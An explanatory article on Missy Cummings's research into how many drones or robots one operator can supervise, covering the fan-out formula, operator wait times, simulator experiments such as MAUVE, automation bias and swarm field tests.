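# Missy Cummings on how many drones one operator can supervise

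## How is the number of drones one person can supervise calculated?

Missy Cummings is an engineer who studies how people work with automated machines. She was a US Navy officer and pilot from 1988 to 1999, one of the Navy's first female fighter pilots, and now directs the autonomy and robotics center at George Mason University. Duncombe (2026), in *Q&A*, an interview for *Physics Today*, reports that she wants designers of autonomous systems to heed the hard lessons of aviation. The US military needed several people to operate each large drone, a problem Cummings took up with Paul Mitchell, then a master's student, while she was teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 2000s. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, counted a crew of three in direct control of every Predator, plus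 a support staff many times that size. The military wanted one operator to supervise several aircraft instead. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, attributed this to a drive to streamline operations and reduce staff. They cited a 2005 Defense Department roadmap that called for research into when a single pilot might control several unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs) at once.

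Designers of multi-drone control stations need to estimate how many vehicles to assign each operator. Roboticists already had a formula for this number, which they called fan-out. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argued that the formula overestimates it because it omits the time vehicles spend waiting for a human.

### Supervisory control

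In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in at intervals instead of steering it continuously. For example, one air traffic controller can look after many aircraft because the pilots on board fly them.

A drone has no pilot on board, so the question is which parts of the pilot's job the machine takes over. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell divide the job into nested loops. The innermost loop is flying, or keeping the aircraft stable and in the air. The next loop out is navigation, which includes following a route, arriving on time and staying out of no-fly zones. The outermost loop is managing the mission and payload, where someone watches the sensors and decides what the aircraft should do next. A further loop, monitoring the aircraft's own systems, runs intermittently alongside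 the others.

If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too; a stalled aircraft, for example, cannot follow its route. The operator must therefore attend to flying first, and flying by hand takes up most of their attention, leaving little for the navigation and mission of even one drone. So this innermost loop must be automated before one person can supervise several drones. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed the existing studies of multi-drone control and found that every research team had automated this loop without explicitly discussing the choice. They added that the technology was already available in all drones, and that some organizations resisted it and insisted on a human "flying" the vehicle for reasons that were more cultural than technical.

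In the outer loops automation is a matter of degree. The usual yardstick is a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank proposed at MIT in 1978:

| Level | Who decides and who acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human decides and does everything without help |
| 2–4 | The computer offers all the options (2), a few of them (3) or a single suggestion (4) |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves (management by consent) |
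| 6 | The computer announces an action and carries it out unless the human vetoes it in time (management by exception) |
| 7–9 | The computer acts, then informs the human always (7), on request (8) or at its own discretion (9) |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone |

One drone can have several levels of automation at once, for example level 10 for flying and level 4 for choosing targets. Cummings and Mitchell criticize earlier experiments for assigning a single level to the whole system, since a single level doesn't show in which control loop automation has reduced the operator's workload.

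### The original formula

Fan-out comes from ground robotics. Olsen and Goodrich's 2003 paper *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* defined it as an estimate of how many robots one user can operate effectively at once. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a simple robot that drives in whatever direction the user sets and stops when it meets an obstacle. Its neglect time is the time until it reaches the next turning point, or the next tree if it drifts off course.

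Such a robot takes up a fraction IT/(NT + IT) of the user's time. For a car the fraction is close to 1, because a driver can hardly look away. Fan-out is the reciprocal of this fraction:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, reach the same result by counting how many other robots an operator can attend to while one runs unattended. The operator has NT seconds in that period, and each of the other robots takes IT seconds. If three interactions fit into that time, the operator can manage three more robots. The "plus one" is the original robot. With a fourth extra robot, the original would drop below the acceptable level of performance before the operator got back to it.

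The argument holds only if the vehicles are identical and independent. For Crandall and colleagues, independence means that no robot can do another's job and that no robot's performance depends on another's. For a mixed team, they replace the formula with a check that each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to the rest of the team. The argument also assumes that the operator turns to each vehicle the moment it needs help and never causes a delay, an assumption Cummings and Mitchell later criticized. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, similarly object that the model assumes ideal conditions and ignores false alarms.

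An early test gave the formula fair but incomplete support. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood had eight people search simulated mazes with 18 robots each, more than anyone could use, and measured fan-out as the average number of robots active. The three types of robot differed in intelligence but had the same controls. Olsen and Wood could not time interactions directly because they happen largely in the user's head, so they calculated interaction time by dividing the time a robot stayed active after a command by the measured fan-out. If the formula was right, the result should be the same for all three types because their controls were identical. Average fan-out ranged from 1.5 for robots that stopped at the first obstacle to 5.1 for robots that planned a way round, while the calculated interaction figure stayed close to 3 for all three types.

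The fit was worse when Olsen and Wood varied the robots' speed. Slower robots can go longer without help, so people kept more of them running, but the interaction figure also rose. For one type of robot, it went from about 2.5 to 3.5 as fan-out went from 1.6 to 4.4. Olsen and Wood attribute the rise to the effort of monitoring more robots and switching between them. If they are right, interaction time grows with the number of machines, so it isn't a fixed property of a machine and its controls, and the formula relies on a value that depends on the number it is meant to calculate.

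Utilization, an older measure of workload, is the share of working time in which an operator is busy with a task. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance declined significantly above about 70% utilization, including a 1978 analysis of air traffic controllers' workload. The original fan-out formula assumes that the operator spends all of a vehicle's neglect time working on other vehicles, which implies 100% utilization. Capping utilization at 70% would by itself reduce the formula's result by 30%. But utilization is also a crude measure. It treats all busy time alike, and it gives a low workload score to an operator who is idle because they haven't noticed a problem.

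### Adding the waits

In each cycle, a vehicle runs unattended until its performance drops below the acceptable level. The drop may be sudden, as when an engine or sensor fails, or gradual, as when a navigation system slowly loses accuracy. In the original formula, the operator starts work on the problem immediately. Cummings and Mitchell add a wait time (WT), the time a vehicle spends in a degraded state because of delays in human attention or decision. This wait time is the sum of two kinds.

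Queue wait is the time a drone waits while the operator is busy with another. People solve complex problems one at a time, so if two drones need help at once, the second waits until the operator finishes with the first. Mitchell and colleagues model the operator as the single server of a queue in which urgent tasks can move ahead of others. In such a queue, a small increase in the time spent on each vehicle can cause a much larger increase in waiting, especially when many tasks are already in line.

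Awareness wait (WTSA in the papers) is the time a drone waits because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. It depends on situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an operator who overlooks a message that a drone can no longer release its weapons. The drone is useless for the rest of the mission, and the time until the operator sends it home is awareness wait. Such delays can last from seconds to minutes. They are the hardest to model because situation awareness declines both when the workload is high and tasks compete for attention, and when it is low and the operator is bored or complacent. Reducing the operator's workload therefore may not shorten them.

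With both waits included, the 2008 formula is

WT = sum of queue waits + sum of awareness waits

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

The waits go in the denominator because they begin only after the neglect time has run out, when the vehicle should already have been getting help. They in effect lengthen the interaction, so the packing argument still applies, with longer blocks to fit into the same neglect time. This is a modelling choice more than a strict deduction. A drone that waits unnoticed takes none of the operator's attention, so IT + WT no longer measures workload. It measures how long each vehicle is not operating properly in each cycle, which is arguably what a commander cares about.

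Cummings and Mitchell also identify an interaction wait, the time a drone spends degraded while the operator works out what is wrong with it and what to do. This wait comes in brief moments for someone steering a robot directly, but it can be long for someone composing a new mission. They do not add it to WT, since interaction time already includes diagnosing the problem, solving it and communicating the solution, and adding it would count the same time twice. The 2005 version of the formula put all the waits into WT and then subtracted the interaction wait in the denominator, which is equivalent.

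IT also includes switching cost, the time an operator who turns from one drone to another needs to recover a correct picture of the second drone's situation. Cummings and Mitchell would have liked to measure this time separately, but their software logged cursor movements and the use of controls. From these logs they could tell when an operator was engaged with a particular drone, but not when this subtle mental transition took place. They suggested that physiological measurements or a more carefully designed scenario might isolate it. Olsen and Goodrich thought that getting reacquainted with each robot's situation was probably the largest contributor to an upper bound on fan-out, however capable the robots. Crandall and colleagues point out that a robot's performance may keep falling while the operator catches up, so the operator has to turn back to it early.

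### A worked example

Suppose each drone can go 600 seconds without attention and each interaction takes 60 seconds. These are illustrative numbers, not measurements. The original formula gives 600/60 + 1 = 11 drones. WT here means the average wait per drone per cycle. With a WT of 60 seconds, the corrected formula gives 600/120 + 1 = 6 drones. With a WT of 120 seconds, it gives 600/180 + 1, or about 4. The last column of the table doubles the neglect time.

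| Wait time per cycle | Fan-out, NT = 600 s | Fan-out, NT = 1,200 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s (original formula) | 11 | 21 |
| 60 s | 6 | 11 |
| 120 s | 4.3 | 7.7 |

Longer neglect time raises the result in both formulas, but by less when there is waiting. Each additional drone requires 60 more seconds of neglect time without waiting, and 180 more seconds with 120 seconds of waiting.

The two formulas differ more sharply when interactions get faster. If a better interface cuts IT from 60 to 30 seconds, the original formula's result rises from 11 drones to 21. The corrected formula's result, with 120 seconds of waiting, rises from 4.3 to 5. Cutting IT to zero would raise it only to 600/120 + 1 = 6, whereas the original formula has no upper limit. If most of the delay came from operators who had not noticed a problem, an engineer who relied on the original formula could work on faster controls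 and gain very little.

Increasing neglect time can have drawbacks too. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that takes orders written in formal logic. It might run on its own for a long while, but writing the orders could take so long that the user ends up worse off. More automation can also lengthen the waits. Mitchell and colleagues expected awareness waits to be longest at very low and very high levels of automation, so a change that raises neglect time may also raise wait time.

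Cummings and Mitchell intend the corrected formula only as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person can control, not as an exact prediction. The limit is more conservative than the old one, but the formula still assumes identical, independent vehicles. How far the limit falls depends on wait time (WT), and in their simulation it fell by as much as 67%. Wait time is not listed in any vehicle's specification, and it varies with the person, the display and the pace of the mission. It also varies with the number of vehicles, since a lone drone never has to queue, so a wait time measured with four drones may not hold for eleven.

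## What happened when people supervised four simulated drones?

Mitchell and colleagues built a simulator called the Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment (MAUVE) to measure these waits. One operator supervised four identical, independent drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defenses. The drones flew themselves and took off with a complete plan for hitting 19 targets. Each target had a 10-second window for arming the weapon, followed by a 20-second window for firing it. A drone that reached its target circled there until the operator acted, so if the operator forgot about it, it might not finish its route.

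If nothing unexpected happened, every drone would arrive 30 seconds early. But new targets and threat areas appeared, superiors changed their orders, and system failures forced drones to return to base. Each participant flew an easy session with 7 such events and a hard session with 13, some of them in clusters of two or three within a minute. Each session lasted 30 minutes, and the simulation ran at about four times real speed to fit in a strike that normally takes hours.

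Twelve people took part, ten men and two women, with an average age of 26. Nine were military officers or officer trainees, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operational experience with drones. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues did not consider them experts and warned that more training could change the results significantly, especially by shortening awareness waits.

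The main comparison was between four displays, each with only three users:

| Display | What the operator saw | Who armed and fired | Automation level (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Arrival times and deadlines as text | Operator | 1 |
| Timeline | The same information as colored bars covering the next 15 minutes | Operator | 2 |
| Timeline with advice | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods and suggestions for moving deadlines | Operator | 4 |
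| Management by exception | The timeline, with notice of each action and up to 30 seconds to veto it | Computer | 6 |

### How long the drones waited

The software logged every click, and an experimenter took notes. The researchers used these records to reconstruct each session and sort the drones' waits into three types. They counted a wait as an interaction wait if the operator was working on the waiting drone, and as a queue wait if the operator was busy with another drone and turned to this one promptly afterwards. They counted all other waits as awareness waits.

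| Kind of wait | Mean per session | Share of waiting, easy session | Share of waiting, hard session | Correlation with performance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 81.5 s | 32% | 17% | −0.26 |
| Queue | 35.0 s | 5% | 11% | −0.59 |
| Awareness | 263.7 s | 63% | 72% | −0.89 |

The means are totals for a 30-minute session, not the length of a typical wait. Mitchell and colleagues list them beside an average of 0.333 wrongly destroyed targets, which is the study's eight such errors divided by its 24 sessions. The 2008 paper is less clear because Cummings and Mitchell describe the interaction figure as the time from selecting a drone in trouble to sending it a solution, which sounds like a single event. In the average session, at least one drone was waiting for a total of 346 seconds, or about a fifth of the time. This is less than the sum of the three means because waits could overlap.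 Awareness waits varied widely between people, from 10 seconds in one session to 831 in another.

The 2008 formula's wait time leaves out interaction waits. Without them, awareness waits make up an even larger share of the total, about 93% in the easy session and 87% in the hard one.

There are two reasons to treat these figures with some care. First, awareness wait was the leftover category, so it would seem to include time when an operator knew a drone was stuck but had decided to abandon it. In the 2008 paper, Cummings and Mitchell describe it more narrowly, as time when a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing else. Second, the strong correlation with performance is partly a result of how the researchers calculated the two measures. They added 30 seconds of waiting for every missed target and 45 for every missed damage assessment, and operators also lost points for both.

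Contrary to the researchers' predictions, awareness waits were shortest under management by exception and longest with the advice display. Their explanation is that all the operators had plenty to do, so nobody was bored and any relief helped. However, the overall effect of the display on awareness waits was not statistically significant (p = 0.144), and three people per display is too few to rule one out. The number of unexpected events had a much clearer effect (p = 0.001).

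Mitchell and colleagues concluded that there will be a clear upper limit on the number of vehicles one person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles become, because awareness waits were the largest source of delay. The experiment shows only that newly trained operators lost a lot of time to problems they had not noticed, whichever display they used. The conclusion also relies on a prediction that no future display or training could remove most of this delay.

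### From waiting times to capacity

Cummings and Mitchell then put the data from the hard session into the original fan-out formula and into their corrected one. Including the waits lowered the computed number of drones by 36% to 67%, depending on the display, with the smallest reduction under management by exception.

These percentages imply long waits relative to the time operators spent helping. For the corrected formula to give a result 67% lower, the wait time must be at least twice the interaction time; for a 36% reduction, it must be at least 56% of the interaction time. Readers can't redo the calculation because Cummings and Mitchell do not list the neglect and interaction times they used. The session totals above can't replace them because the formula needs times per cycle.

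A bigger limitation is that the number of drones was always four, so the experiment never observed the point at which adding another drone made performance worse. The capacities were calculated with a formula, and testing them requires studies that vary the number of drones. Cummings and Mitchell note that the corrected formula, unlike the original, reflected how badly users of the advice display struggled with their four drones. This is weak support for the formula, since those struggles produced the waiting times that went into it.

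I would therefore take the 36% to 67% as evidence that waiting can matter a great deal, but I wouldn't apply the same reduction to other systems.

Cummings and Mitchell urge caution in applying their specific results to other domains, because one outside factor, the number of unexpected events, changed the wait times so much.

### Why advice made performance worse

In the easy session, people did about equally well with all four displays. In the hard session, users of the advice display scored lowest, although its designers had meant it to make their work easier. Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee report in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management* that these users did significantly worse than people who had the same timeline without the advice (p = 0.027).

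The advice concerned bottlenecks, periods when several drones would need the operator at once. An algorithm searched the next 15 minutes for them, and the display highlighted them by muting the colors of everything else. It then suggested a target whose deadline the operator could ask to postpone. A simulated commander granted or refused each request, with a probability that depended on how many seconds (t) remained before the deadline:

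P(approval) = 1 − e^(−t/450)

This gives a request about a 12% chance of success one minute ahead, 49% five minutes ahead and 86% fifteen minutes ahead. Participants did not know the formula, but they had learned in training that early requests were more likely to succeed.

Users of the advice display made an average of 27 requests in the hard session, more than any other group. Mitchell and colleagues observed that people often kept asking for a particular delay until the last possible moment, even though they would have done better to give up the target and attend to the other drones. Postponing one target also changed the drone's arrival time at all the later ones. The algorithm did not take this into account, so following its advice removed one bottleneck but sometimes created another.

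The operators in effect tried to perfect the whole schedule when they needed to deal with the next few minutes. The predictions were fairly reliable up to five minutes ahead and much less so at ten to fifteen, but the display did not show this. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies*, Cummings and Mitchell explain that operators under high workload treated all the predicted bottlenecks as equally likely. The paper's conclusion states that operators could adequately weigh uncertainty, but this is probably a slip, since the abstract matches the discussion, and Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee later wrote that operators did not weigh uncertainty adequately.

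The timeline also drew attention away from the map. On the two displays where operators armed and fired from a timeline, many rarely looked at the map and often sent drones straight through threat areas. Some tried to fire when the timeline showed a firing window and found that the drone was circling the wrong target. People with the plain table had to keep comparing it with the mission clock on the other screen. They developed a regular scan, much as pilots do, and performed better than the researchers had expected.

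A second experiment supports the view that the problem was the design of the advice rather than advice itself. In *Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management*, Cummings and Brzezinski (2010) replaced the heavy highlighting with dashed outlines and added a chart that let operators preview the effect of a delay before requesting it. Fifteen new participants supervised four drones in the same simulator, five with each of three displays. Participants who could preview the effect on a single drone scored higher than those with only a timeline (p = 0.009), but those who could preview the effect on all four drones did not. The four-drone preview gave more complete information, but participants had to combine four charts to judge one decision, and they often switched the preview on and off to work out what had changed.

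### Two responses to overload

In some hard sessions, operators reached a point that Cummings and Mitchell call cognitive saturation, where they could no longer combine information from several sources, judge uncertainty or put their tasks in the right order. Some then dropped one or more drones and concentrated on the rest, which the researchers call cognitive shedding. Others tried to keep all four going and missed most of their deadlines.

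Mitchell and colleagues describe a case of each. One operator became confused about where to send a drone after a new target appeared, tried several wrong routes and gave up on the drone. It circled for over seven minutes and missed its three remaining targets, while two of the others stayed close to their best routes. A second operator left a drone circling for nearly five minutes before noticing. While trying to rescue its mission and run the other three, he left another drone circling for several minutes and sent it through a threat area. He missed six targets. He did much better with the remaining drones once he stopped trying to save the first.

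Cummings and Mitchell conclude that overloaded operators did better when they temporarily concentrated on fewer drones. That is plausible for this mission, because the drones were independent and neglecting one meant missing only that drone's targets. But the researchers did not assign people to a strategy, and the second operator may have been struggling more to begin with. Someone who copes by ignoring a drone also probably shouldn't be counted as able to supervise four.

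### Wrongly destroyed targets

Sometimes superiors removed a target from the list during the mission. A red message and a sound alerted the operator, who then had to stop the attack. Participants destroyed seven such targets in the hard sessions and one in the easy sessions, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.034). Each person nominally had three chances to make this mistake in the hard session and two in the easy one, but that explains only a small part of the gap. The error rate per nominal chance was about 19% in the hard sessions and 4% in the easy ones.

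Under management by exception, the computer would attack a removed target unless the operator intervened. Users of this display had the highest overall scores, but they destroyed more wrong targets than users of either timeline on which operators fired manually. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that this may be automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer proposes or does without looking for evidence against it. Operators may have come to regard arming and firing as the computer's job and stopped checking its actions against the latest orders.

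The evidence for this is thin. The differences between displays were far from statistically significant (p = 0.878), and there were only eight errors to compare. People with the plain table made the most errors, which automation bias can't explain because they fired every weapon themselves. Mitchell and colleagues attributed those errors to high workload and a scanning routine that had become automatic. People using management by exception did intervene, correctly cancelling an arming or firing action 13 times. In 8 of those cases, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps than clicking the veto box. Mitchell and colleagues took this as a sign that they understood the situation.

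Mitchell and colleagues also base this concern on the Iraq war, when the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Its operators had failed to recognize that it had locked onto aircraft instead of enemy missiles. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that management by exception may be unacceptable for releasing weapons, even if it raises overall performance, but may suit missions such as reconnaissance, where a mistaken action does less harm.

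## Why do studies give answers from two vehicles to more than a hundred?

Every operator in the MAUVE experiment had four drones. Other experiments varied the number, and their results differ widely. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared simulator studies by the largest number of vehicles one person controlled effectively. The lowest figures came from people who handled both the navigation and the camera of small drones, who managed one drone without help and two with an autopilot or audible alerts. The highest figure, twelve, came from one of Cummings's own experiments.

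### Twelve missiles

Cummings ran that experiment with Stephanie Guerlain, and the journal *Human Factors* published it in 2007. It simulated the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that can accept a new target in flight. Forty-two Navy personnel each monitored 8, 12 or 16 missiles and redirected them to urgent targets while also doing secondary tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three performance measures, and their situation awareness fell too. Cummings and Guerlain noted that air traffic controllers similarly do worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. They concluded that 70% utilization was a valid warning threshold for this task. Since nobody supervised 13, 14 or 15 missiles, the limit could be anywhere between 12 and 16.

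Twelve is high because the operators had little to do for each missile. The missiles flew and navigated themselves, so the operators only had to choose targets. The missiles were also fast and never came back, so there was little time or fuel to intervene in any other way.

How long an urgent target waited depended on how operators handled chat messages as well as on the number of missiles. In *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, Cummings (2004) describes a chat window that superiors used to send operators questions. Training had stressed that chat was the least important task, yet many operators answered every question before turning to an urgent retargeting problem. Those who kept answering for more than ten seconds after such a problem appeared had lower overall scores (p = 0.008). In the fan-out formula, this delay counts as time in a queue, which operators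 lengthened by answering chat first.

The figure of twelve may not carry over to other operators. Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, gave 42 university students the same three missile loads and could not confirm the earlier estimates. The evidence on situation awareness is also mixed. Cummings (2004) reported no significant difference in awareness between workload levels among 42 Navy subjects. She suspected that the chat questions she used to measure awareness were not sensitive enough, or that they distracted the subjects.

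### A direct test of the corrected formula

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, ran the kind of test that MAUVE could not provide. Twelve people directed teams of 2, 4, 6 and 8 simulated robots through a maze to collect objects. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying something in a camera image. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

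People collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, and then the gains stopped. They also lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. Crandall and Cummings put the best team size at four to six, and noted that the exact number depends on how much a robot is worth compared with an object. If each robot had been worth ten objects, a smaller team would probably have been better.

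They then checked whether each formula could predict this result from data on a single team size. The original formula failed because its answer rose almost in step with the number of robots in the team measured. Interaction time hardly changed between team sizes, but neglect time changed a great deal. With only two robots, people had time to spare and kept adjusting routes unnecessarily, which cut short the periods when a robot ran alone. A designer who measured neglect time with a small team would have concluded that the robots needed more attention than they did.

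Cummings's formula gave much the same answer whichever team the data came from, because longer waits in the larger teams offset the longer neglect times. This supports including waits in the formula. But Cummings and Mitchell had offered the formula as an upper limit, and its answers were below the four to six robots that people could handle in this experiment.

### The best number and the largest number

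Fan-out is the largest number of vehicles an operator can handle, but a commander may care more about which number gives the best mission result. Cummings, Nehme, Crandall and Mitchell addressed that question in *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (2007), with a model relating the operator's performance to the cost of a mission.

The model's cost includes fuel, missed targets and the delays caused by inefficient human decisions. The model combines data from human operators with simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes to a plan and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre solution. Comparing a perfect operator with a realistic one, who loses time to poor decisions, communication problems and mental load, shows how much human delays add to this cost.

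For a mission to suppress air defenses, the model put the best number at two to four drones and predicted much worse performance beyond about five. An operator might be able to handle a fifth drone even if the mission would cost more than with three. The best number also changes with the number of targets and the penalty for missing them, so two to four is a result for this mission rather than a general limit on human attention.

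In *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013) based a computational model on a literature search. In their account, each added vehicle contributes less to the mission than the one before, until total productivity falls. This agrees with the maze experiment, where the number of objects levelled off while the losses grew.

Later models replaced average times with simulations of the whole mission. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, used recorded sessions to estimate four things: how a vehicle behaves with the operator's help, how it behaves alone, how long the operator takes to turn to the next vehicle, and which vehicle the operator chooses. They then used these estimates to simulate missions under changed conditions, such as a new interface. The model still assumed that the vehicles were identical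 and that the operator handled them one at a time. Nehme's doctoral work at MIT allowed for mixed vehicle types. He and Birsen Donmez also worked with Cummings on linking delays in attention to utilization, the share of time the operator is busy, so that a model could include the effects of overload and boredom.

### Too little to do

Boredom matters more as vehicles become more capable. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013) had people supervise a four-hour simulated mission that required their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the condition. According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, each participant watched four drones, created search areas for them and labelled targets as hostile or friendly. The researchers filmed the participants to see when they were paying attention.

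On average, people spent almost half of the four-hour session distracted, and their ability to concentrate on the screen declined over time. They checked their phones, read or got up for snacks. The mission required work 5% of the time, but most people made extra work for themselves and were busy for 11%.

If four drones take up 5% of an operator's time, then 56 would take up 70%. A designer who relied on that calculation could overestimate the operator's spare capacity, because it leaves out how long a drone waits for someone who is looking at a phone. The study doesn't support assigning fewer drones per person either, since more drones would have given these operators more to do and might have kept them more alert.

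The study could not show whether some distraction improves performance, as MIT News suggested it may, because the researchers did not assign anyone to be distracted. The top performer paid the most attention. The runner-up scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the time, because he checked back at regular intervals, which shows that some people can divide their attention well. A follow-up, *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), compared four-hour sessions with and without periodic alerts. The alerts seemed useful for people who were distracted much of the time, but possibly not for those who could concentrate without them.

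Researchers disagree about whether better design could keep people's attention from fading when they monitor a system. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, contrasts two explanations. Hancock blames laboratory displays that bore people and take away their sense of control, which real workplaces need not do. If he is right, Mitchell and colleagues were too quick to conclude that awareness wait sets a firm limit on the number of vehicles. Warm and his colleagues argue that automation makes lapses more likely by turning operators into monitors, however good the display. Some awareness wait would then remain in any highly automated system.

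### Watching cars and commanding swarms

In most of these experiments, the same person had to notice problems and fix them. Bogg and Birrell separated the two jobs in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025). Twenty-four people watched three to nine simulated self-driving cars in a suburban setting modelled on Coventry, England. They only had to decide whether a car needed help and, if it did, pass it to a separate remote operator.

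Situation awareness was highest with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. Participants with three cars tended to micromanage, as people had with two robots in the maze, and handed over cars that did not need it. The sources disagree about nine cars. Bogg and Birrell's abstract describes temporary surges to nine as manageable without significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that performance dropped considerably. It also gives an average response time of 13 seconds.

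Five to seven vehicles per person is close to the maze result, even though these people never have to intervene. This suggests that noticing problems takes up a good deal of an operator's capacity by itself. The figure also isn't a complete staffing ratio, because it leaves out the operators employed to take over the cars.

The figure of more than a hundred comes from field exercises. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues worked on a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) program that tested swarms of aerial drones and ground rovers in mock towns on military training sites. In the university's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander, who did not steer individual vehicles, to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

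The final exercise involved more than 100 vehicles. Commanders rated their own workload every ten minutes, and body sensors were used to make a second estimate. That estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commanders still completed the missions. The result is more realistic than one from a simulation with students because trained people used real machines in heat and wind. But completing a mission is a looser standard than keeping every vehicle working properly.

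### What each study counted

Much of the spread disappears once the tasks stand side by side:

| Vehicles | The operator's job | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones | Navigate and search with each drone, with some automated help | Effective control in the simulator | 2 |
| Attack drones | Manage each drone's schedule and attacks | Lowest mission cost | 2–4 |
| Maze robots | Give each robot goals and identify objects | Objects collected, robots lost | 4–6 |
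| Self-driving cars | Watch each car and call for help | Awareness and quality of monitoring | 5–7 |
| Cruise missiles | Choose new targets for each missile | No significant drop in performance | 12 |
| Swarm | Choose plays for groups | Mission completed | Over 100 |

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues found part of this pattern in 2007 when they compared studies of operator capacity. One operator could handle four or five vehicles when the vehicles had some help with navigation and the operator approved each important decision. Capacity reached eight to twelve only where the automation could act on more of its own decisions. However, they assigned the automation levels themselves after the studies were done, and most of the studies relied on expert observation to judge whether performance was acceptable. The trend is therefore suggestive, but it can't establish a limit for any given level of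 automation.

Cooperation between vehicles accounts for another part of the spread. The drones in MAUVE never took over one another's tasks. One study in the 2007 comparison arrived at eight vehicles by assuming that they would decide among themselves which was best placed for a task, which other studies had left to the operator.

### Does the swarm refute Cummings?

The swarm result refutes the idea that people can supervise only a handful of vehicles, however capable the vehicles are. It is less of a problem for the fan-out formula, which assumes that the vehicles are independent and that the operator must interact with each one separately. Crandall and colleagues stated in 2009 that their model did not cover an operator who commands a group as a unit.

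To apply the formula to a swarm, one can treat each group as a single vehicle. If one command covers g vehicles, then

total vehicles = g × (NT/(IT + WT) + 1)

where all the times now refer to a group. As an illustration, an operator who can supervise four groups of 25 has 100 vehicles, while the fan-out is still four. The published account of the field exercises does not give neglect, interaction or wait times, so nobody can use it to check whether the formula would have predicted the result.

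Redefining "vehicle" lets the formula fit any number of vehicles, so it predicts nothing until the designer says what counts as one unit, and why. Waiting also does more harm when the unit is a group, because a commander who fails to notice a stalled group leaves 25 machines idle instead of one.

The adjusted formula works only if the operator can ignore problems with individual vehicles. If each of 100 drones needs one minute of individual attention per hour, together they need 100 minutes of work every hour, which is more than one person can do. A swarm searching a town can leave a broken drone behind and carry on. But Adams also has package delivery in mind, and there someone has to deal with a drone that comes down in a street, even if the other 99 arrive on time.

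### Exceptions and shared fleets

NASA researchers working on civil aviation have come to a similar view. They study "m:N operations", in which a team of m remote pilots shares N aircraft. NASA's working group has suggested that the pilots' workload depends on how many exceptions require a human, not on the number of aircraft itself.

Saephan and Sadler, in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (2025), calculated how the load from one routine task grows. They took recordings from an earlier experiment in which licensed pilots managed 4 or 12 simulated air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco. A northbound flight needed seven radio calls to air traffic control, and the average call took about 14 seconds. Saephan and Sadler then simulated 1,000 half-hour sessions for every fleet size from 4 to 12, with one pilot making all the calls. In their queueing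 model, if ρ is the pilot's utilization,

average wait = average call length × ρ/(1 − ρ)

With 4 aircraft, the pilot was busy 28% of the time and a call waited about 6 seconds. Tripling the fleet to 12 raised the pilot's busy time to 80% and the wait to 56 seconds, almost ten times as long. With fleets of 6 to 10, the pilot's busy time stayed between 40% and 70%, the range that earlier research associates with good performance.

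That range is a best case, because the model includes only routine calls and allows no time for switching between aircraft. In the original experiment, pilots with 12 aircraft rated their workload close to the top of the scale. The number of aircraft alone is a poor guide to workload. Under the equation, if each aircraft needed half as many calls, 12 would keep the pilot about as busy as 6 do now.

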